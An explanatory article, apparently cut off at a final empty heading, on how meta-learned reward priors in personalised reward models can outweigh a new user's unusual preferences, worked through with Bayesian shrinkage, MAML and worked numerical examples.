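# When a meta-learned reward prior overrides what a new user actually wants

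## What is a meta-learned reward prior?

A meta-learned reward prior is the expectation about people's preferences that a reward model carries over from earlier users to a new one. A reward model gives an output or behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot arm's movement, a score that predicts how much a person will like it. Developers use these scores to train AI systems or to pick the best of several candidate outputs. Most reward models give an output the same score for every user. A personalised reward model can adjust its scores to one user after a handful of judgements, but only because it starts from a prior about what users tend to want. This prior helps with most users, but it can outweigh what a person with unusual preferences has told the system.

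### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models learn mainly from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt or task, with a label saying which one the user prefers. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

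where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle and receives a detailed answer and a concise one. The reward model gives the detailed answer 1.5 and the concise answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the user will choose the detailed answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 0 would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

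The formula allows for inconsistent choices. A person whose reward gap is 1 will still pick the concise answer about one time in four, even if their preferences haven't changed. The formula is a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce choices and how often people err.

Let w be the reward for a detailed answer minus the reward for a concise one, and suppose the average user has w = 1. Ruth, a new user, has w = −1, so she picks the concise answer 73% of the time.

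### Why one user's feedback is not enough

A single reward model for everybody cannot serve both Ruth and the average user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use the same contrast between people who like detail and people who like concision, and point out that a shared model averages the two groups. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) quantify the problem with an example. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that always gives the majority's choice disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that mixes the two answers in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time.

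Ruth will give too few judgements to train a separate reward model on them alone. Suppose she compares five pairs of answers, one detailed and one concise in each pair, and picks the concise one four times. Five binary choices can distinguish at most 32 kinds of user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fits reward models that describe each response by 4,096 numbers. Countless ways of weighting those numbers would reproduce Ruth's five choices but predict different choices for a sixth pair.

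In the same study, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a population-wide reward to 140 users of a large preference dataset, then fitted a personal correction for each of 60 new users. With five pairs per user, the correction lowered accuracy on new pairs by 1.2 percentage points because it fitted noise. With up to 50 pairs, it never beat the population-wide reward. The method did recover individual tastes that they had planted in artificial data, so the failure was not simply due to a broken estimator. However, the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

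The standard way to address this shortage is meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks or users so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. Each training example is a whole user, rather than a single labelled pair as in ordinary training. The procedure splits an earlier user's judgements into two parts. It adapts the model on the first part, which stands in for a new user's few-shot feedback, and tests the adapted model on the second. It then changes whatever all users share so that the same adaptation would have worked better, and moves on to the next user.

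Barreto and colleagues give a mathematical reason to measure the size of a training set by its users rather than its pairs. They derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. With a fixed number of people, the bound eventually stops shrinking, however many pairs each person labels. It falls to zero only as the number of people grows, because meta-learning has to learn how people vary, and more labels from the same person add nothing to that knowledge.

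The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. For personalisation, this means assuming that the next user resembles the earlier ones about as much as they resembled each other. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) state the distribution assumption explicitly in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with demonstrations rather than preference pairs, and already called what their model learned a "reward prior".

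### Four ways to adapt

The first family of methods fine-tunes from a shared starting point. Training looks for starting weights that a few small corrections can turn into a good reward model for any one user. The best-known algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Its inner loop moves the weights ψ a short way in the direction that best reduces the error on one user's pairs: ψ′ = ψ − α∇L(ψ), where L is the error, ∇L its slope and α the step size. Its outer loop changes ψ itself so that ψ′ does well across all the training users. For a new user, only the inner loop runs. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to language models under the name Meta Reward Modeling.

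A second family of methods infers a latent user vector, a short list of numbers that summarises a person's taste. One network, the encoder, turns the user's labelled pairs into a range of plausible vectors. A second network takes a response and a vector and returns a reward. Both networks stay fixed for a new user, whose feedback affects the rewards only through the vector. Variational Preference Learning, from Poddar and colleagues, is the main example for language models.

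The third family fixes a small set of shared reward functions and fits only their weights for the new user. Barreto and colleagues call the shared functions reward features. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also requires a user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. If one function rewards thoroughness and another rewards brevity, an average user might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and Ruth 0.2 and 0.8. Fitting two numbers takes far less feedback than fitting thousands. However, LoRe's published accuracies need correcting because the released code formatted preferred and rejected responses differently, so stray brackets and quotation marks revealed the right answer. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both alike, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model LoRe builds on. The bug was in the data preparation and doesn't affect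 the design itself.

In the fourth family, the new user's examples go into the model's input, and no weights change. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), add a separate transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to an existing language model. They train it on many groups to predict some of a group's opinions from the others. At test time it needed 15 or 20 examples. They tested it on 22 US demographic groups, 14 countries and individual survey respondents, and it matched their opinions better than the alternatives they tested. They also trained a separate reward model for each group on the same few examples. This did worse than ordinary fine-tuning of the language model, and they suggest overfitting as a possible reason. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, use no separate network and put the user's labelled pairs in the language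 model's prompt. They trained on synthetic personas, with more than a million preferences generated by other language models, but the method also did well with real people.

### The origin in robotics

Meta-learning from preference pairs began in robotics. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) wanted to let people teach a robot arm a new task by comparing short clips of its behaviour, as described in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. The leading method at the time, PEBBLE, learned each task in isolation and needed up to tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than anyone would be willing to make.

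Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained a reward model with MAML on ten simulated household and manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each task had 25 variations with different object positions, for 250 reward functions in total, and each variation supplied 6,000 pairs. A programmed reward labeled the pairs instead of a person. They then used one twentieth of PEBBLE's feedback to test the model on six new tasks, including opening a drawer and closing a window. The arm learned almost all of them with a success rate near 100%, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same reduced amount of feedback.

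Whenever new answers came in, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to its weights from pre-training on earlier tasks, then adapted it to all the answers collected so far. A version that continued from its latest weights did worse.

The six test tasks were new, but they used the same arm and the same kind of objects as the ten earlier ones. The closest thing to a clash came when a person, rather than a program, taught the arm to close a door. PEBBLE made real progress there, although it had failed entirely at closing a window. The likely reason, according to Hejna and Sadigh, is that the arm can close a door by slamming into it, whereas the reward prior favoured grasping the handle first, as the earlier tasks had required. They list this as a limitation of their method, because pre-training constrained the reward too strongly. They expected training from scratch to beat adaptation on a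 task well outside the earlier range, but did not test this.

Four people each gave 48 preferences in a simple reaching task, as a test of how the method handles careless answers. The method kept working until a user's agreement with the true reward dropped below about 75%. Four users are too few to establish that threshold, but the result shows that the prior can compensate for some mistakes, as its designers intended.

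### Bayes' rule and what plays the part of the prior

Bayes' rule describes how an expectation and new evidence should combine. In words: the probability of a preference after the feedback is proportional to its probability before the feedback, multiplied by the probability that a person with that preference would have given this feedback. In symbols, with w for the preference and D for the user's answers,

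p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The term p(w) is the prior, and the choice model gives the likelihood, p(D | w). The denominator p(D) is the probability of the answers averaged over all values of w, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reward gaps of earlier users follow a bell curve around w = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2% of them prefer concise answers, and Ruth, at −1, is four standard deviations from the average. Her five choices, four concise and one detailed, are about 20 times as probable for a person at −1 as for a person at 1. But under the prior, a person at −1 is about 3,000 times less likely than a person at 1, so after the feedback the value 1 is still about 150 times as probable as −1.

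The most probable value lies in between, at about 0.48. Ruth's answers alone would give −1.39, the gap at which a person chooses the concise answer four times in five. This shift from the value an individual's own data gives toward the population average is called shrinkage. At 0.48, the adapted model predicts that Ruth will choose the detailed answer 62% of the time. This is down from 73% before personalisation, but the model still predicts the wrong answer.

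Few of the methods above carry out this calculation explicitly, but each has something that acts as the prior. In fine-tuning, the prior comes from the starting weights and the small number of update steps allowed from them. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that MAML can be rewritten as inference in a Bayesian model with parameters that all tasks share.

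Latent-vector methods come closest to the textbook definition of a prior, because they specify a probability distribution over user vectors and penalise the encoder for departing from it. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for simulated control tasks that draws a pool of candidate vectors from the prior, asks a person to compare behaviours, and keeps the candidate that contradicts the fewest answers. Because the algorithm can only choose from this pool, it cannot recover a preference that resembles none of the candidates, whatever the person answers.

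With shared reward functions, the prior lies in the choice of functions and the range of weights the method allows. When there is only one function, LoRe's rule against negative weights means every user must like what the others like. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on artificial users designed to disagree, where LoRe with one function scored 51%, close to chance. Their method, which allows negative weights, scored 89% with one function. It represents each user's weights as a population part plus a personal deviation and penalises large deviations, which is mathematically the same as a bell-shaped prior centred on the population.

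When the model takes a user's examples as input, the distribution of training users acts as the prior, though no component is labelled as one. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) reported that a transformer trained on data drawn from a chosen prior learns to approximate the Bayesian prediction under that prior. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) and *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) found the same for other families of statistical models. FSPO's reward prior therefore reflects the synthetic personas in its training set and, indirectly, the language models that generated them.

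The approximation can fail where true Bayesian updating would not. Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence will override any prior that gives some probability to every preference. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved that a simple one-layer transformer can keep assigning some users the wrong probabilities no matter how many binary answers they give. The network averages a user's answers and decodes the average with a single rule fixed in training, and no such rule is right for every user. In their analysis, adding the user's response times removes this bias. GPO and FSPO use much larger networks, to which the proof does not directly apply.

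### When the prior overrides the user

A reward prior overrides a user when the user's answers express a real preference but the adapted model still predicts the population's choice on the same kind of comparison. Ruth's case fits this definition because she chose the concise answer four times out of five, and meant it, but the model still favours the detailed one.

On another day, Ruth might by chance have chosen the concise answer three times, or all five. Such random error pushes estimates to either side of the truth and tends to even out over many users, whereas the prior always pulls estimates for people with uncommon preferences toward what most users prefer. With this prior, no set of five such answers could make the model predict that Ruth prefers the concise answer. Even if she had chosen it all five times, the most probable gap would be 0.29, and the model would still give the detailed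 answer a 57% chance.

The prior is sometimes right to discount a user's choices. Among people with the average gap of 1, about one in eight will choose the concise answer at least three times out of five, through slips or passing moods. A model that relied only on those choices would start sending short answers to people who mostly want long ones. With the prior, the model estimates a gap of 0.67 after three concise choices out of five. It then gives a 66% chance that the user will choose the detailed answer, so it still correctly predicts what those users usually prefer.

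The answers alone do not show which case has arisen. If the bell curve describes the population correctly, about six in seven people who answer exactly as Ruth did prefer detail, so the model's prediction is right for most of them, though wrong for her. If Ruth's taste is more common among new users than it was among earlier ones, the prediction is wrong more often than the model's probabilities imply.

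## When does pulling a new user toward earlier users help, and when does it hurt?

Shrinkage lowers the error for most users and raises it for a few. Which users it hurts depends on how much people differ, how much feedback each person gives and how noisy that feedback is. These relationships are hard to see with five either-or choices, so suppose Ruth gives numerical ratings instead, which makes the formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

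### The data weight

Ruth rates how much better a detailed answer is than a concise one, giving a negative rating when she prefers the concise one. Let w be her true preference, the average she would reach if she kept rating forever. Each rating equals w plus a random error with variance σ², and her n ratings average y. Earlier users' true preferences follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ².

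Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Without the constants, the product is

exp(−(w − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−n(y − w)² / 2σ²)

Two bell curves multiplied together make a third, which peaks where (w − m)/τ² = n(y − w)/σ². Solving for w gives the estimate:

estimate = (1 − λ)m + λy, where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here λ is the data weight, the share of the estimate that comes from Ruth's own feedback, and the rest comes from earlier users. σ²/n is the sampling variance, which measures how far her average is likely to stray from her true preference by chance. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the same weight and notes that the resulting estimate has the lowest expected squared error if the prior is correct.

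The weight also equals n / (n + σ²/τ²), so the prior counts as much as σ²/τ² ratings. If earlier users were nearly alike, τ² is small, so a new user needs many ratings to outweigh the prior.

### Four ratings against sixteen

Suppose earlier users' values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while Ruth's true value is −1. (These numbers are on a different scale from the reward gaps in the earlier example.) The noise in her ratings has a standard deviation of 2, so the prior counts as much as 2²/0.5² = 16 of her ratings.

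Ruth gives four ratings, which happen to average exactly −1, her true value. The data weight is 4/20 = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4. The variance of the final bell curve is λσ²/n = 0.2, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3. The whole interval is positive, so the model predicts with confidence that Ruth likes detail, although her ratings correctly showed that she dislikes it.

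The variance depends on the number of ratings but not on their values, so ratings that contradict the prior don't make this model any less certain. A user whose four ratings averaged 2, exactly matching the prior, would get an interval of the same width as Ruth's. Ruth's ratings alone would give an interval of about −3 to 1, which is much wider but does contain the true value.

The next table shows what happens if she keeps rating and her average stays at −1.

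| Ratings | Data weight | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.82 | 0.87 to 2.77 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.19 to 1.19 |
| 33 | 0.67 | −0.02 | −0.58 to 0.54 |
| 134 | 0.89 | −0.68 | −1.00 to −0.36 |

The estimate equals (32 − n)/(16 + n), so it turns negative at the 33rd rating. The interval first reaches −1 at the 134th.

An interval that excludes the truth for so long can still be a valid 95% interval, because the 95% refers to users drawn from the prior. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of guarantee for a method that infers how much a user values each of 16 to 29 qualities of a text or caption. They simulated users from the method's own prior, which treats all the qualities alike and uses no data from earlier users. Averaged over these simulated users, nominal 90% intervals contained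 the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But for Ruth, the interval after four ratings would contain −1 only if those ratings averaged about −8.6 or lower, which almost never happens.

Ruth's preference is six standard deviations below the mean. If preferences followed a bell curve, only about one person in a billion would have one that low. Real populations often have more unusual people than a bell curve fitted to the majority implies, and a prior with heavier tails would pull less strongly on a user this far from the mean.

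### Lower total error, with no promise to anyone

The case for shrinkage does not rest only on trusting the prior. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proved that it can lower total error whatever the true values are. They considered p unknown quantities, each observed once with a random error of variance 1. The obvious method takes each observation as the estimate of its own quantity, and its expected total squared error is p. James and Stein instead multiplied every observation by the same factor,

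1 − (p − 2) / (x₁² + … + x_p²)

where x₁ to x_p are the observations. With three or more quantities, this method has a lower expected total error for every possible set of true values. If all the true values are 0, the total is 2, against 10 for the obvious method when there are ten quantities. The advantage fades as the true values move away from 0, but never quite disappears.

Efron's chapter explains the factor as a prior learned from the data. If the true values follow a bell curve around 0 with variance A, the correct weight on the data is 1 − 1/(A + 1). A is unknown, but the more widely the observations are scattered, the larger it is likely to be. The term (p − 2)/(x₁² + … + x_p²) is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A + 1). With ten quantities and A = 1, estimating A instead of knowing it raises the expected error by only 20%. A meta-learned reward model relies on the same idea when it uses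 the spread of earlier users to set the weight on a new user's data.

The theorem protects a reward model's users less than it might seem to. It covers the total error of a group whose own data determine how much its members' estimates are shrunk, so the estimates for a scattered group are automatically shrunk less. A reward model usually learns its prior once and then applies it to people who arrive later. If those people differ from the earlier ones, the theorem doesn't rule out a rise in their total error.

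The theorem concerns the group's total error, so shrinkage can still make the estimates for some members worse. The classic example is a baseball study in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). It used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. According to *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024), Efron and Morris started with Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter who was batting .400, because they expected an extreme player to make the test harder for shrinkage. They then looked for other players with exactly 45 at-bats.

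They converted the averages to a scale on which chance errors have a variance of about 1. The weight on each player's own average was 0.21, so each prediction moved almost 80% of the way to the group's average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01. The shrunken predictions were closer for 15 players and further off for three, including Clemente. His prediction dropped from .400 to .290, and he went on to hit .346. Shrinkage therefore hurt his prediction only slightly that season, increasing the miss from 54 points to 56.

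A simulation in Efron's chapter shows the loss more clearly because it repeats the experiment 1,000 times. Nine of the ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimate of each of the nine, but it raised the error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron calls the risk to such cases the "tyranny of the majority".

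The loss for a single member can be even larger. In the baseball setting, Efron and Morris calculated that shrinkage could raise one player's expected squared error to 4.6 times what it would be otherwise. They also tried capping how far a prediction could move from the player's own average. One version kept 80% of the expected benefit and reduced the worst case to 1.5 times. It predicted .351 for Clemente, very close to what he hit. But it did worse than full shrinkage for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, because it raised his prediction only to .218 instead of .244. Nobody could tell from 45 at-bats that Clemente's start reflected real talent and Munson's bad luck, but Efron and Morris knew about Clemente from earlier seasons.

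### The condition for harm

How unusual must a user be before shrinkage makes their estimate worse? Let d be the distance between the user's true preference and the population mean, and v = σ²/n the sampling variance. Without shrinkage, the expected squared error is v. With shrinkage, the estimate has a systematic error of (1 − λ)d, because it covers only a fraction λ of the distance from the mean to the user. Its random error also shrinks by the factor λ. The expected squared error is therefore

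(1 − λ)²d² + λ²v

Shrinkage hurts when this exceeds v. Moving λ²v to the other side gives (1 − λ)²d² > v − λ²v, and the right-hand side equals (1 − λ)(1 + λ)v. Dividing both sides by 1 − λ gives (1 − λ)d² > (1 + λ)v. Substituting λ = τ²/(τ² + v) then leaves a simple condition:

d² > 2τ² + v

Shrinkage hurts a user when the square of their distance d from the population mean is greater than the sampling variance v plus twice the prior variance τ². With four ratings, v = 1 and τ² = 0.25, so it hurts users for whom d² > 1.5, or d is more than about 1.22. This distance is 2.45 standard deviations of the prior, and about 1.4% of users are further out if the prior is right.

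The gains for the other 98.6% are large. A user exactly at the population mean has an expected squared error of 0.04 with shrinkage and 1 without it. The average over all users is 0.2 with shrinkage. Ruth is at a distance of 3 from the mean, so her expected error is 0.64 × 9 + 0.04 = 5.8, nearly six times the error from using her ratings alone.

More feedback makes the harm smaller but spreads it to more users. As ratings accumulate, v approaches 0 and the threshold for d² falls toward 2τ², which about 16% of users exceed. Most of them lose very little by then, because both methods' estimates are close to the truth. When feedback is scarce, only very unusual users lose, but they can lose a lot.

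The figure of 1.4% assumes that the prior has the right width. Suppose the true standard deviation of people's preferences is 1, but the model has learned 0.5. The threshold stays at 1.22, because it depends on the variance that the model uses, but 22% of users now lie beyond it. Shrinkage still reduces the expected squared error across users from 1 to 0.68. In this example, it increases the average error only if the true standard deviation exceeds 1.22, almost two and a half times what the model assumes. A developer who checks only average error could therefore miss a prior that is far too narrow.

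A prior can easily be too narrow when its data came from few earlier users or from very similar ones. *Meta Dynamic Pricing* (2019) addresses this problem for a company that learns a shared prior from pricing experiments on a series of products. If the company knows how much products vary, it can safely use its latest estimate of the prior's mean. If it must also estimate the variation, the paper recommends widening the prior by an amount that depends on the estimation error. Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, extend the method to tasks that involve a sequence of decisions. Their guarantees require about N² times as many earlier tasks before the prior helps if the algorithm must learn the prior's spread rather than being given it, where N is the number of attempts per task. The weight given to a new user's own data depends on how much users differ, which takes more data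 to learn than what the average user wants.

Recent work on personalised reward models reports the benefit of shrinkage mainly as an average. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of two generated images a person will prefer. Like the method of Eldagla and colleagues, its method penalises a user's deviations from a set of population weights, so it shrinks estimates in the way derived above. Among users with 31 to 60 training pairs, it predicted 77.1% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.4% without the population part and 69.3% with one set of weights for everybody. The 0.7-point gain from shrinkage could mean a small improvement for everyone, or a larger one for most users and a loss for a minority.

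Shen and colleagues used language models to simulate users, with up to 100 comparisons per user. The researchers' Bayesian estimates varied less from one sample of feedback to another than estimates fitted to the user's answers alone, but the simulated users often preferred the outputs built from the less stable estimates.

### Two kinds of user

The bell curve gives a gradual pull, but some preferences come in distinct kinds. Suppose 99% of users want answers of type A, 1% want type B, and everybody's feedback matches their true preference 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, as Efron's chapter notes, the odds after the feedback equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of A. Feedback favouring B is four times as likely to come from a B user as from an A user (0.8 against 0.2), so each piece of it divides the odds by 4, while each piece favouring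 A multiplies them by 4.

Only the net count of answers matters. Three more answers for B than for A cut the odds on A by a factor of 64, which leaves A ahead at about 1.5 to 1. A fourth brings the factor to 256 and puts B ahead with a probability of 72%.

If a user wants B, there is a 94% chance that at least three of their first five answers favour B. But the model recognises a B user only if all five do, which happens 33% of the time. Four answers for B and one against give a net count of three, which is not enough. The table compares Bayes' rule with two cruder methods.

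| Method after five answers | A users misread | B users misread | All users misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict A | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Follow the majority of the user's answers | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Bayes' rule with the 99-to-1 prior | 0.03% | 67% | 0.7% |

Bayes' rule is wrong for the fewest users possible, but it is still wrong for two thirds of the B users and only slightly more accurate overall than a system that ignores feedback. Following each user's own answers would treat both groups equally but produce about eight times as many mistakes.

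Which method is better depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The comparison above counts every misread user equally. If misreading a B user did ten times as much harm as misreading an A user, the best policy would switch to B once the user had given two more answers favoring B than A. The system would use the same prior but act on a lower probability of B.

A prior with two distinct groups also recovers from a bad start differently than a bell curve does. After ten answers, the model correctly classifies 88% of B users, and it then treats them fully as B users. Under the bell curve, the estimate for Ruth keeps moving closer to her actual preferences as she answers more questions, but it always stays partway between them and the majority's. A prior that mixes several groups can combine the two behaviours if one of the groups resembles her.

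### When the prior is wrong

So far the prior has mostly been correct, and Ruth has just been unlucky to be a rare kind of user. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how much a system loses when the prior itself is wrong. Its main example is Thompson sampling, a method for learning while acting. In each round, the system draws one possible user at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would suit that user best, and updates its beliefs based on the real user's response.

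Let H be the number of rounds and B the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the one the system uses. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two priors give to any one event, so it runs from 0 for identical priors to 1 for priors with nothing in common. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the wrong prior costs at most

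2 × H² × ε × B

in expected total reward, compared with the same method under the true prior.

The bound grows with the square of the number of rounds, H, for two reasons. In each round, the wrong prior changes the probabilities of the system's actions by at most 2ε on average, so the chance that the system ever departs from what it would otherwise have done is at most 2Hε. Once it has departed, it can lose up to B in each of H rounds. For some priors the loss does grow with H², so no general bound can be much tighter.

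If ε is 0.001, B is 1 and a user stays for 20 rounds, the bound is 0.8. The most anyone could lose is 20, so the system is nearly as good as one with the true prior. If ε is 0.05, the bound becomes 2 × 400 × 0.05 = 40, which is twice the largest possible loss and so gives no information.

The bound becomes vacuous once ε reaches 1/(2H), which can happen with only a small error in the prior. Suppose the true population mean in Ruth's example were 1.9 instead of 2, with the same standard deviation of 0.5. The total variation distance would be about 0.08, so the bound would be vacuous from the seventh round on. The actual loss might still be small, since the bound describes the worst case, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

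In the long run, feedback can still correct a wrong prior if the prior gives some probability to the user's real preference, which is called a "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues object that many systems never get enough feedback for that. Their example is a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. Likewise, a guarantee about what happens after 33 ratings is of little use to a user who gives four.

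Even an informative bound covers only the average over users. Suppose 1% of new users want B and the learned prior gives them no probability, so ε is 0.01. Over five rounds, with a maximum reward of 1 per round, the bound is 0.5 out of a possible 5. The system will never offer B users what they want, so each of them loses the full 5. The average loss over all users is still only 0.05, well within the bound.

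In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied regret, the reward a system misses by not always taking the best action, for one particular true reward model instead of on average over the prior. If each model represents a type of user, average regret is the sum of each type's regret times its prior probability, so the regret for a type with probability p can be as large as the average divided by p. With an average regret of 1, a type that makes up 1% of the prior could have a regret of 100.

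Liu and Li then found a tighter limit for the simplest case, with two actions and two possible types of user. If p is the prior probability of the user's true type, regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(T/p), and they constructed examples in which it grows that fast. Other things being equal, cutting a group's prior probability from 50% to 1% raises this limit about sevenfold. When the prior strongly favours the true type, the limit is proportional to √((1 − p)T) instead, which approaches zero as p approaches 1. A prior that strongly favours the majority type therefore nearly eliminates regret for those users but allows large regret for the minority.

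Some of the loss comes from how the system chooses its actions. In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues used 16 kinds of task, four of which made up 90% of the cases. Thompson sampling with a learned prior soon began each task with an action that suited one of those four kinds. It never tried the few actions that earned little reward in any task but would have shown which kind of task it was. A method that plans one step ahead, using a prior learned from the same mix of tasks, earned far more on average by trying one of these informative actions first and then choosing the action that suited the task.

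## Why does fine-tuning from a shared starting point stay close to it?

A few small fine-tuning steps leave a model's weights near where they began. In simple models, this has exactly the same effect as a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior centred on the starting point, even though fine-tuning methods contain no explicit data weight and no bell curve of earlier users.

### MAML's two loops

A small example shows where MAML's starting point comes from. Suppose a model has one weight, its estimate of how strongly a user prefers detailed answers on the rating scale. The shared starting value ψ is 0, and the next two training users are Omar, whose ratings average 1, and Lena, whose ratings average 3. For simplicity, each user's support set (the ratings used to adapt the model) has the same average as their query set (the ratings used to check the adapted model).

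The inner loop makes a copy of ψ for each user and moves it toward the support ratings. If it covers a fifth of the distance, Omar's copy ends at 0.2 and Lena's at 0.6, which are 0.8 and 2.4 below their query ratings.

The outer loop adjusts ψ to reduce those errors. Raising ψ by 1 raises each adapted value by only 0.8, because the inner step cancels a fifth of the change. MAML accounts for this by differentiating the query error through the inner step, which gives the factor of 0.8. With an outer step size of 0.1, ψ rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × (0.8 + 2.4), or about 0.26. MAML then discards the two copies and moves on to other users.

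If Omar and Lena were the only users, ψ would settle at 2. Their adapted values would be 1.8 and 2.2, so their errors would cancel. In this model, the starting point becomes the average preference of the training users. Adding one person like Ruth, with a preference of −1, to 99 users who average 2 would lower it only to 1.97.

### How a few steps act as a prior

Now a new user gives n ratings that average y. Let the error be half the sum of the squared differences between the ratings and the estimate w. Its slope is n(w − y), so a step of size α changes w by −αn(w − y). Each step therefore covers a fraction αn of the remaining distance to y. After k steps from ψ,

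w = (1 − αn)^k × ψ + [1 − (1 − αn)^k] × y

This is the Bayesian estimate from the rating example, with ψ as the population mean and 1 − (1 − αn)^k as the data weight. Setting that weight equal to τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) gives the variance of the implied prior:

τ² = (σ²/n) × [(1 − αn)^(−k) − 1]

When αn is small, τ² is close to kασ², so doubling either the step size or the number of steps roughly doubles the variance. Grant and colleagues showed that the equivalence is exact for linear regression with any number of weights.

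Ruth's four ratings average −1, their noise has a standard deviation of 2, and fine-tuning starts at 2. With a step size of 0.05, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the average.

| Steps | Data weight | Estimate for Ruth | Standard deviation of implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.68 | 2.88 |
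| 20 | 0.99 | −0.97 | 9.26 |

One step gives an estimate of 1.4, the same as Bayes' rule gave with the population's true spread of 0.5. Five steps bring the estimate just below zero, but choosing five steps amounts to assuming that people's preferences vary almost three times as much as they do.

Unlike a real prior, the implied prior changes with the amount of feedback. Many implementations average the error over a user's examples instead of summing it, and Grant and colleagues write MAML this way. The weight on the data is then 1 − (1 − α)^k, which doesn't depend on the number of ratings. With a step size of 0.2 and one step, Ruth's estimate is 1.4 after four ratings and still 1.4 after 134, where Bayes' rule would give −0.68. More feedback makes the direction of the step more reliable, but the step covers the same share of the distance. To give ratings more weight when a user provides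 more of them, the developer has to allow that user more steps.

With several weights, how far each one moves depends on how much the user's examples vary in the feature it applies to. Suppose Ruth also dislikes a formal tone, but her examples differ a lot in length and hardly at all in formality. If each step covers 20% of the remaining distance for length and 1% for formality, five steps cover about 67% and 5% of the original distances. The adapted model would then fit her taste in length fairly well but stay close to the population's taste in tone.

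The error on preference pairs isn't quadratic, so the formulas hold only approximately. On the original reward-gap scale, the average user was at 1, and Ruth chose the concise answer four times out of five. Steps of size 0.1 on the summed Bradley-Terry error take the estimate from 1 to 0.73, 0.50, 0.29, 0.10 and −0.06. After two steps, the estimate is close to the 0.48 that Bayes' rule gave. After five, the model would predict that she chooses concise answers. The same answers from Ruth are used at every step, so the model's prediction for her depends on when the developer stops training.

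For neural networks, Grant and colleagues interpret each stopping point as a peak of an implicit posterior distribution, though not necessarily the highest. *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (2018) uses the same interpretation. Ordinary MAML learns only the centre of the implied prior, because the developer fixes the step size and the number of steps. Grant and colleagues point out that an algorithm could learn a matrix of step sizes from earlier tasks, which would let the data shape the prior's spread as well.

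### Meta Reward Modeling

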